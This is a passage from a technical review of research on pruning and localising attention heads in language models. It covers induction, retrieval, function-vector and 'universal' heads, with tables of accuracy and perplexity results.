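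However, Bansal and colleagues made a separate ranking for each test. Using a ranking from a different test worked about equally well only up to the removal of 50% of the heads. At 70%, using the ranking from ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test, sharply lowered scores on two common-sense tests. A single ranking averaged over all 14 tests worked better. When they used averaged rankings to remove 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLPs, average accuracy without worked examples in the prompt fell by 5 points. None of the 14 tests required the model to write out a long solution.

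Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (October 2026) combined the two approaches in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* by training on/off gates while freezing all the model's own weights. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, chosen heads removed | Perplexity, as many random heads removed |
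| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 (61%) | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 (39%) | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 (37%) | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

The model improves when it loses most of its heads, probably because setting 1,200 gates to suit Wikipedia text adapts it to that text. This is a mild form of training, even though no weights change. Training the gates instead on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, produced a different, smaller set of heads: 558 in GPT-2 XL and about a quarter of the heads in each Pythia model.

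The heads that were unnecessary for Wikipedia text had other uses. The intact GPT-2 XL could take the first 32 tokens of a passage from its training data and reproduce the next 32 exactly for 5,540 passages. After pruning, it could do this for only 473. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro present this as an advantage, because reciting training data raises privacy and copyright problems. But it also means a model can lose an ability almost completely while its perplexity improves.

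### Heads that do little on a given input

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, counted the heads that contribute little to a given input in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, they scored every head, zeroed those that looked inactive and recorded the model's answer. The zeroed heads could therefore differ from question to question.

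They compared 12 scores, made from six measures of a head's attention weights, value vectors or output, each with and without dividing by its layer's average. The table gives the share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Chosen by attention to first token | Chosen by the best other score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
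| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The 12.2% is slightly flattering, because it uses whichever score and threshold worked best for each model on the same test. Still, one score was best for eight of the 14 models:

relative output size = average length of the head's output ÷ average of that length over all heads in the layer

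The norm of a head's output is a better guide to whether the head can be removed than its attention to the first token, because zeroing a head removes exactly its output. If the norm is small, the residual stream hardly changes. A head that attends mostly to the first token has a small output only if that token's value vector is small and the remaining attention adds little.

For example, suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a start marker with value (0, 0) and 10% to a token with value (0, 50). Its output is (0, 5), which is longer than the (0.2, 4.0) from the invented head in the first section, even though its attention pattern makes it look inactive. Another head can look active because it spreads its attention over many ordinary tokens, yet add almost nothing because their values are all close to zero.

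The first token's value vector isn't exactly zero in real models either. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) studied five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and found that it was typically 5–30% as long as other tokens' value vectors (*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*).

Attention to the first token also varies a lot between datasets. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to include all heads that gave the first token more than 7.7% of their attention on MMLU, but more than 26.5% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The MMLU threshold is low enough to include heads that hardly use the first token as a sink. The thresholds for relative output size were almost the same on the two tests, at 0.46 and 0.44.

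A head with a large output may still be dispensable if other heads can replace it, so a count based on output size may well underestimate the share of heads a model could lose on a given input, here put at 12%. But the heads in this count can't be permanently deleted, because a head that is dispensable on one input may matter on another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama 2 7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub.

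### Removing the same heads for every input

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed a fixed set of heads. They chose the heads that attend most to the first token, but left the first and last layers intact. The table shows accuracy before and after they removed 12.5% of the heads.

| Model | Total heads | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K |
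| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 272 | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 67.3% → 66.9% | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,152 | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |

Removing these heads barely lowers scores on the multiple-choice tests, but Qwen3 4B loses most of its ability to solve grade-school maths problems without them. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question requires only one good prediction, while a written solution requires many in a row. If pruning added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 100 tokens, only 37% of the correct solutions would remain correct, which happens to be the share that Qwen3 4B kept. This doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B kept 91%.

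The choice of test can change which pruning method looks better. With 25% of its heads removed, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.1% on the multiple-choice tests, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Sok and colleagues compared this with Wanda-SP, a method that uses the sizes of weights and activations to choose which parts to remove. With Wanda-SP, perplexity rose only to 10.8, but average accuracy was lower, at 57.2%.

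Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, remove heads only from the higher layers, then rescale the vectors in the residual stream because removing heads changes the size of those vectors. Across 27 datasets, their method outperformed earlier methods that remove whole components without retraining, especially at generating text.

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), a pruning method for large language models, removes every head that uses a shared set in order to delete it. In Llama 3.1 8B this means removing heads four at a time, so three unneeded heads may stay because the fourth is useful.

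### Single heads that break a model

Removing certain other heads, by contrast, damages nearly everything the model does. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads. They studied them separately because the same few kept turning up in searches for heads specific to maths, code or other skills. The table shows the change in points after removing one head.

| Model | Head | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
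| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1H31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | L1H23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1H31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −2.2 | −23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

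All the universal heads are in the first two layers. L1H29 and L1H31 don't back each other up, because removing either one alone lowers the maths score by 81 points. They behave more like the series pair in the previous section.

The general tests are multiple choice, and random guessing would score about 31% on average. A model that normally scores around 70% can't fall much more than 38 points on them, whereas a maths score can fall to zero. So the smaller drop on general tests doesn't mean that L1H29 matters half as much there.

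Without L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B loses the ability to write a coherent answer. It assigns an extremely low probability to every option in a multiple-choice question, and on GSM8K it often repeats one sentence of its reasoning. On one set of programming problems it always writes the same function, which checks whether a number is prime, and on another it prints a string of backticks. Its maths score is therefore weak evidence about whether L1H29 does any arithmetic.

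Attention sinks offer a possible explanation. If the early heads help to make the start marker a harmless place for attention to go, removing them might cause later heads to spread their attention over ordinary tokens and add unwanted information at every position. Together, these errors could push the stream into states that the later layers did not receive in training. The evidence is thin. L0H31 attends mostly to the start marker, yet removing it damages maths less than removing any other universal head in this model. Bair and colleagues say that the idea needs deeper analysis. One test would be to remove L1H29 and check whether later heads still attend to the start marker.

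These heads may also help explain why first-token attention did so badly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could use it to zero only 1% of heads. A score based on sink behavior would select L0H31 early, and removing that head alone lowers scores on general tests by 13 points. Sok and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the first layer intact.

The most extreme case is in Gemma 7B, which has 448 heads. Mudarisov and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the loss on the next token. Removing L0H12 raised the loss by 79.78, while removing the next most damaging head raised it by 1.68. Assigning equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5. Without L0H12, Gemma 7B therefore does far worse than uniform guessing, because it gives almost all its probability to wrong tokens.

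It is unclear whether L0H12 is related to sinks. Mudarisov and colleagues classify heads by which token usually contributes most to their output, measured as attention weight times the length of the value vector. For L0H12, that token is usually neither the start marker nor the current token.

One such head can also distort an experiment that removes heads at random. Mudarisov and colleagues removed a random quarter of the heads in each layer, so about one set in four should include L0H12. Removing sets that included it raised the loss by 113 to 233, while removing most of the others raised it by 0.4 to 8.1, so an average over all the sets would not be typical of either group.

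The same problem could affect the random control for GPT-2 XL, where perplexity rose to 147. If that model had three heads like L0H12, removing a random 61% of its heads would spare all three only 6% of the time. The high perplexity might then come mostly from losing a few critical heads rather than hundreds of moderately useful ones. Nobody has shown that GPT-2 XL has such heads, but reporting the results for each random set separately would help show whether it does.

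### What "few heads matter" can mean

In Llama 3.1 8B, which heads are removed matters far more than how many. When Sok and colleagues removed about 128 heads from the base version, its GSM8K score fell by 5 points. Removing the five maths heads lowered the instruction-tuned version's score by 41 points. Few heads matter in this model, if that means few are critical when removed alone.

A model could not necessarily run on only its few critical heads, because the heads necessary for a task are not sufficient for it. Removing even a carefully chosen quarter of the heads from Llama 3.1 8B caused a large rise in perplexity. The figures of 60% or 70% come from older models, and the researchers chose the heads to suit particular tests.

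Those counts show that a model can have many more heads than a given test requires. The remaining heads may still be needed for other tasks, such as reciting a passage or finishing a maths problem, so any claim that a model has surplus heads depends on which abilities the researchers tested.

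## How few heads a single skill depends on

The five maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B come from a wider search. Bair and colleagues looked for the five most important heads for each of maths, writing code, swearing and rhyming in six instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

### Five heads per skill

They measured maths with GSM8K and code with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For swearing, they wrote 12 prompts that ask for swear words, such as a list to filter out of blog comments. They counted the profanities in the answers and scaled the counts so that the intact model scored 100. For rhyming, they used 113 prompts and a pronouncing dictionary.

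The table shows the change in points after zeroing the five heads for each skill. The first number is the change on the skill itself, and the second is the average change on four general tests.

| Model | Five heads as a share of all heads | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49% | −40.6 / −1.0 | −11.7 / −0.7 | −80.0 / −0.5 | −18.3 / −2.7 |
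| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74% | −40.8 / −1.3 | −10.4 / −1.0 | −36.0 / −1.2 | −20.1 / −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98% | −22.8 / −1.0 | −6.9 / −1.2 | −73.0 / −1.5 | −32.7 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.26% | −23.3 / −0.2 | −36.0 / −2.2 | −32.6 / −1.4 | −30.1 / −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64% | −60.5 / −1.0 | −34.9 / −3.7 | −61.2 / −0.3 | −27.7 / −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | about 0.9% | −31.7 / −0.7 | −49.0 / −1.8 | −21.8 / −0.1 | −17.4 / −0.6 |

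(The share for Qwen2.5 3B is approximate. Bair and colleagues give the model 32 layers and 512 heads, but they also name heads in layers 32 and 33, so it must have at least 34 layers.)

The general scores fell little on average, partly because the researchers had already removed universal heads from the lists. Some individual scores changed more. Without its five code heads, Qwen2.5 7B lost 9 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, but less than one point on MMLU.

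Code depends on a few heads far more in the Qwen models than in the Llama models. The three Llama models lost about a fifth of their MBPP scores, while the Qwen models lost between 91% and 100%. A better search doesn't close the gap, because the heads that greedy search found in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for only 20 points on code, compared with 55 on maths. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 36% to exactly zero, but it may still be able to program and only have stopped writing its answers in the form the test accepts. This is hard to rule out because Bair and colleagues tried a second code test only on the Llama models.

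They conclude that larger models localise skills more strongly. The maths drop grows from 23 points in Llama 3.2 1B to 41 in the 3B and 8B models, but the smaller models started with lower scores. As a share of the original score, the drop shrinks from 69% in the 1B model to 62% in the 3B model and 52% in the 8B model, perhaps because five heads are a larger part of a small model. The Qwen models lost 50%, 73% and 51% of their maths scores, from smallest to largest, with no clear trend by size.

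The swearing results are the least reliable. In Qwen2.5 14B the average drop was 33 points, with a standard deviation of 30 across random seeds. Six of the 12 test prompts were also used to choose the heads. Because the measure is a simple count of profanities, a drop might also mean that the model refuses more requests, not that it has lost the ability to swear.

### Two heads that read the numbers

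Five is a generous number. Bair and colleagues chose it to allow for noise in the search, and they think that a skill usually has fewer than five task-specific heads. Their lists for Llama 3.1 8B support this. They searched for each skill in four ways, using two greedy methods and two kinds of compressed sensing. Only the following heads appear on all four lists:

| Skill | Heads on all four lists |
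| --- | --- |
| Maths (GSM8K) | L16H21, L15H13 |
| Code | L24H31 |
| Swearing | L11H2 |
| Rhyming | L0H29 |

Removing L11H2 alone cut the number of profanities by 82%. The other heads on each list change with the method, as the low recall of the top five maths heads (0.33 to 0.53) would suggest. So the search reliably identifies one or two heads per skill in this model.

Removing L16H21 and L15H13 together lowers the model's GSM8K score by 35 points. L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum, and earlier research that Bair and colleagues cite found that L15H13 attends to the second.

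The two heads' effects seem to overlap. In one run, removing a single head, probably L15H13 because it comes first on that run's list, lowered the score by 28 points. The one-shot greedy search ranked L16H21 even higher, so the two separate drops would probably add up to at least 56 points, well above the 35-point drop from removing both. This makes sense if the heads behave like the series pair described earlier. A model that has lost one of the two numbers will already get most sums wrong, so losing the other does little extra harm.

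In Llama 3.1 8B, the GSM8K heads also matter for bare calculations. Removing the five of them lowered the model's score by 60 points on Arithmetic, a test of sums without a story around them, and removing the five heads found with Arithmetic lowered its GSM8K score by 37 points. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the score by 23 points on GSM8K but only 2 on Arithmetic, and the searches on the two tests found no heads in common. The "maths heads" in that model probably do something that word problems require and bare sums don't, such as picking out the relevant facts or keeping a written solution on track.

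Even in the 8B model, L16H21 and L15H13 are unlikely to do the maths alone. If they fetch the numbers, some other part of the model still has to combine them. That would help explain why the heads for a task are necessary but not sufficient.

Grouped-query attention also complicates the count slightly. Three of the five Arithmetic heads in Llama 3.2 1B (L11H13, L11H14 and L11H15) share one set of keys and values. The skill may depend on that shared set, which several heads read in parallel.

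### Heads for a question format

Bair and colleagues also searched for heads that dangerous knowledge depends on, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top five heads for each subject had little effect, lowering the biology score by 0.5 points, chemistry by 3.2 and cybersecurity by 2.6.

In each of the smaller Llama models, performance on all three subjects appeared to depend on a single head. Without L0H14, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 64.5% to 23.4% on hazardous biology, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. It also fell from 60.4% to 23.7% on MMLU, which covers many harmless subjects, but its GSM8K score changed by only 1.3 points. Llama 3.2 1B has a similar head, L0H22.

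If removing a head ruins a model's performance on ordinary exam questions (MMLU) as thoroughly as on hazardous ones (WMDP), the head can't be specific to dangerous knowledge. The two tests have a very similar structure, so Bair and colleagues suggest that the head helps the model handle the question format. Any search that uses only one test could have the same problem. A head found with GSM8K might matter for arithmetic, reading short stories or writing an answer in several steps, and only further tests can show which.

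### Retrieval heads

Copying a fact from a long document seems to involve dozens of heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues studied this with a "needle in a haystack" test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They inserted a short sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by copying from the needle.

For each token the model writes, they look at the input token that receives the most attention from a given head. The head scores a point if that token is in the needle and is the same as the token being written. The retrieval score is

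points ÷ number of tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with one token per word, and the model copies it correctly.

| Token the model writes | Where the head attends most | Point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eat | "eat" in the needle | 1 |
| a | start marker | 0 |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | 1 |
| in | "in" in the needle | 1 |
| Dolores | "Park" in the needle | 0 |
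| Park | "Park" in the needle | 1 |

This head scores 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. It gets no point for attending to "Park" while the model writes "Dolores", even though "Park" is in the right sentence.

Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, averaging each head's score over about 600 tests per model. The texts ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, with the needle at ten different depths. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, and only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 30 to 60 would pass this threshold.

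A high retrieval score shows only where a head attends, so the researchers also masked heads and tested the models on new needles. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less.

The models failed gradually. With the strongest retrieval heads removed, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. With more removed, it would write a fluent but invented answer, such as going to the beach. The remaining heads could apparently still retrieve parts of the needle, so no single head was essential for all of it. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, though, 12 heads each copied at least one token in every test. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

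The score doesn't cleanly separate retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "Dolores", an ordinary induction head will attend to "Park", the token after "Dolores" in the needle. The head gets a point for this without using the question, and it could get nearly every point after the first token in the same way. Wu and colleagues consider the two types different because retrieval heads redirect information according to the context, but their score doesn't measure this.

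#### The effect on chains of thought

Masking retrieval heads also makes step-by-step answers worse. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B Instruct on MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Masking either retrieval heads or random heads made little difference when the model answered directly, but masking retrieval heads caused a large drop in performance when it wrote a chain of thought. The model overlooked information in the question and based its reasoning on invented details.

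They suggest that direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the MLPs, whereas a model writing a chain of thought must keep referring back to the question and earlier steps. This is plausible for MMLU but less so for GSM8K, where even a direct answer depends on the numbers in the question. Two other explanations are possible. A 7B model probably solves few GSM8K problems without written steps, so its accuracy can't fall far. A long answer also gives errors more chances to occur, as with the pruned Qwen3 4B. The experiment therefore shows that chains of thought are more fragile without these heads, but not that the heads have a special role in reasoning.

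#### Later ways to find retrieval heads

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects that the copying score misses heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. It also points to evidence that heads chosen for copying in one domain generalise poorly to others. It proposes choosing heads by how much attention they send from the question to the relevant part of the text, using examples from realistic tasks.

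*DySCO* (2026), a method for adjusting attention while a model generates text, uses these query-focused heads because they work well across subjects and long reasoning tasks. It still describes the original copying heads as fewer than 5% of all heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), on optimising retrieval heads in long-context models, keeps the copying score but treats the threshold as adjustable.

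The number of retrieval heads counted in a model depends on whether researchers look for copying or for attention to relevant text, and on the threshold they set. The count of five maths heads means something different, because researchers chose the heads whose removal harms performance most.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

The difference between what a head does and whether a model needs it is clearest in few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers have proposed both the induction heads described earlier and function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task (such as "give the opposite"), to explain this ability.

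Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head two scores. One, the induction score, measures the prefix matching described earlier on a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by an exact copy.

The function-vector score measures whether a head can tell the model which task to do:

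1. Give the model prompts with ten correct examples of a task, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", and record the head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer make sense.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

For instance, if the replacement raises the probability of "slow" after "fast →" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks, then took the top 2% of heads of each kind, or about 20 of each in a model with 1,024 heads.

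A small group of heads can carry most of the information about a task. In every model tested except Pythia 2.8B, adding the outputs of the top function-vector heads to the residual stream on shuffled prompts restored much of the accuracy the model normally has with correct examples.

#### Controlling for overlap

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high on function-vector score.

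This correlation can make induction heads look more important than they are. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the test but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

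They tested accuracy on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to calculate function-vector scores, which guards against choosing heads that happen to suit the test. But they chose function-vector heads for their causal effect on few-shot tasks and induction heads for their attention on random tokens, so the function-vector heads were likely to matter more. The remaining induction heads mattered hardly more than random ones, which is a more informative result, although other heads may have compensated for the loss of some of them.

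The result seems to contradict what Olsson and colleagues proposed about induction heads. Much of the disagreement comes from how they defined in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Model size also matters, since the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

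Induction heads may still help a model develop the ability. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, whereas function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, but Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that makes the more abstract one easier to learn. Researchers could test this by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

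#### Induction over roles

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) suggests what function-vector heads might compute. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, sequences such as "dog tree dog, red car red, sun lamp", where the next word should be "sun". The words are arbitrary, so the model has to work out that the third word repeats the first. It was right 95% of the time.

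Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts with different rules and identified three groups of heads. Heads in early layers mark each word's role in the pattern, heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers fetch the word with that role. (Yang and colleagues call the last group "retrieval heads", but they don't use the copying score.) When they removed heads from any one group, starting with the most important, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. With the least important heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads to get the same effect.

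Heads' scores for predicting the next role correlate strongly with their function-vector scores (0.82) but only weakly with their ordinary induction scores (0.13). The 0.82 is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the role-prediction and function-vector scores both measure the effect of patching on the same kind of puzzle. But the 0.13 supports the view that a head can perform something like induction on abstract roles without being an induction head in the usual sense.

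### Training a model to show the pattern

If induction heads were the source of few-shot learning, encouraging a model to form them might improve its few-shot learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Their training text included short copying exercises, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, an exercise preceded half of the natural text passages, and this share fell steadily to zero. A comparison model of each size trained on natural text alone with the same amount of computation.

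At the two smaller sizes, models trained with exercises generally formed induction heads in earlier layers than models trained only on natural text, but their few-shot scores were about the same. The best-performing variant at these sizes mixed ordinary copying with copying in reverse order. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did better on 19 simple few-shot tasks.

Sabry and Belz then removed either the top induction heads in each layer or the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in few-shot score for natural text and for the ordinary copying exercises.

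| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | With exercises, induction heads removed | With exercises, random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that the exercises made induction more visible but left the models less dependent on it, perhaps by creating backup heads. The evidence is mixed. The measurements are noisy, since removing random heads improved one model by 17%. At 0.5 billion parameters, the difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads was 10 points for the model trained on natural text and 14 for the one trained with the exercises, which goes against the claim that the exercises reduced dependence. At 1 billion, the model trained on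 natural text had the earlier and stronger induction heads, so the exercises didn't make induction more visible there.

The results at the smaller sizes still show that earlier induction heads don't guarantee better few-shot learning. In every model, removing the heads with the highest induction scores did more harm than removing random ones. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's findings, because Sabry and Belz didn't protect induction heads that were also function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw similar damage before they added that control.

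### Consistency and specificity

A list of important heads for a task is more useful if the same heads matter from one example to the next and matter less for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They measured both in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John name task, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

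For each example, they used a gradient-based approximation of activation patching to score every head and MLP, and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's circuit contains the components that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. They then calculated

consistency = average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task by removing its own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

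They used two scoring methods, called EAP-IG and RelP. The table also includes circuits made of individual neurons inside the MLPs.

| Circuits made of | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The same heads and MLPs recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as removing its own. Circuits of neurons are far more task-specific, but very few neurons recur across examples.

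The small specificity gap is weak evidence against maths heads, because the two studies removed very different things. Bair and colleagues removed five heads after setting aside the universal ones. The other study removed the EAP-IG circuit for addition, which in Llama-3.2-3B contains about 29 heads and all 28 of the model's MLPs. Removing every MLP would ruin almost any task, so we would expect a small gap even if a few of the heads were specific to addition.

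Li and Subramani partly addressed this by dividing each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts that belong to only one task. For most tasks, removing a task's exclusive parts hurt other tasks at least as much as its own. The only exception was addition, where the removal eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This fits the evidence that arithmetic depends on a few specialised components, although the exclusive parts can include MLPs as well as heads.

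The scoring method also strongly affects which components end up in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Whether a head is included can therefore depend more on the method than on the task. None of the six tasks required a long written answer, so the results may not extend to chains of thought.

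In Llama-3.2-3B, fourteen MLPs and three attention heads were the only components that appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. The table shows where the three heads attend from the last position of the prompt, averaged over the tasks.

| Head | Attention to start marker | Attention to body of prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% |

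L4H10 mostly attends to the start marker, the usual pattern for an attention sink. L9H21 splits its attention between the start marker and the prompt. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads do.

L15H18 attends to whatever the task is about. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in the Mary-and-John task. If tested only on addition problems, it would look much like the number-reading heads in Llama 3.1 8B. None of the three shared heads is among the top five that Bair and colleagues found for maths, code, swearing or rhyming in the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

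## How an iteration head works

The iteration head that Cabannes and colleagues found in small transformers finds its target by position, whereas induction heads and retrieval heads find theirs by content, such as an earlier copy of the current token or the words that answer a question. At each step the model writes, the iteration head fetches the next input, and the model combines it with the last state it wrote. Despite the name, an iteration head consists of two attention heads in successive layers, with an MLP between them.

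### Iterative tasks

Cabannes and colleagues call a task iterative if it can naturally be solved by updating a running state with the rule sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ) from the first section. They trained models on three such tasks, each with L inputs, x₁ to x_L. The starting state s₀ is 0 for parity and the polynomial rule.

| Task | Possible inputs | F(s, x) | Example inputs | States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
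| Copying | 0 or 1 | x | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Parity | 0 or 1 | s + x modulo 2 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Polynomial | 0 to 10 | s·x + 1 modulo 11 | 3, 5, 2, 4 | 1, 6, 2, 9 |

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so the third state in the last row is 6 × 2 + 1 = 13, which becomes 2.

Copying does not use the previous state. Parity does, but the order of the inputs does not affect the final answer. Order matters under the polynomial rule, so swapping the 5 and the 2 in the example changes the last state from 9 to 10. This rule is still a little easier than it looks, because the first state is always 1, whatever the first input, and any later input of 0 resets the state to 1. Inputs before the last reset do not affect the final state, and about 95% of random input sequences of length 32 contain at least one reset.

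### Why it is hard to answer in one token

A model that has to give the last state straight away doesn't have to spend one layer on each update. It could instead compute the last state directly from all the inputs. That needs no extra layers, but the formula grows with every input. For four inputs under the polynomial rule it is

s₄ = x₄x₃x₂ + x₄x₃ + x₄ + 1 (modulo 11)

and for 32 inputs the longest term multiplies 31 of them.

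Cabannes and colleagues use a rough model to estimate how many inputs a stack of layers can multiply together. A head multiplies a query, a key and a value, so one attention layer can form products of up to three numbers from the stream. Two layers can multiply up to nine inputs and three layers up to 27, so a product of 31 inputs needs four layers. The estimate leaves out the MLPs and the softmax, so it is a rule of thumb rather than a proven limit.

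Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can do much better than one update per layer. For any rule with a finite number of states, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. The trick is to combine updates before applying them to a state. Under the polynomial rule, an input x followed by an input y turns s into

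y(xs + 1) + 1 = (xy)s + (y + 1)

Two numbers, xy and y + 1, therefore describe the combined effect of both inputs on any state. The model can merge neighbouring pairs in parallel, then merge the results, and so on. Five rounds reduce 32 inputs to one combined update.

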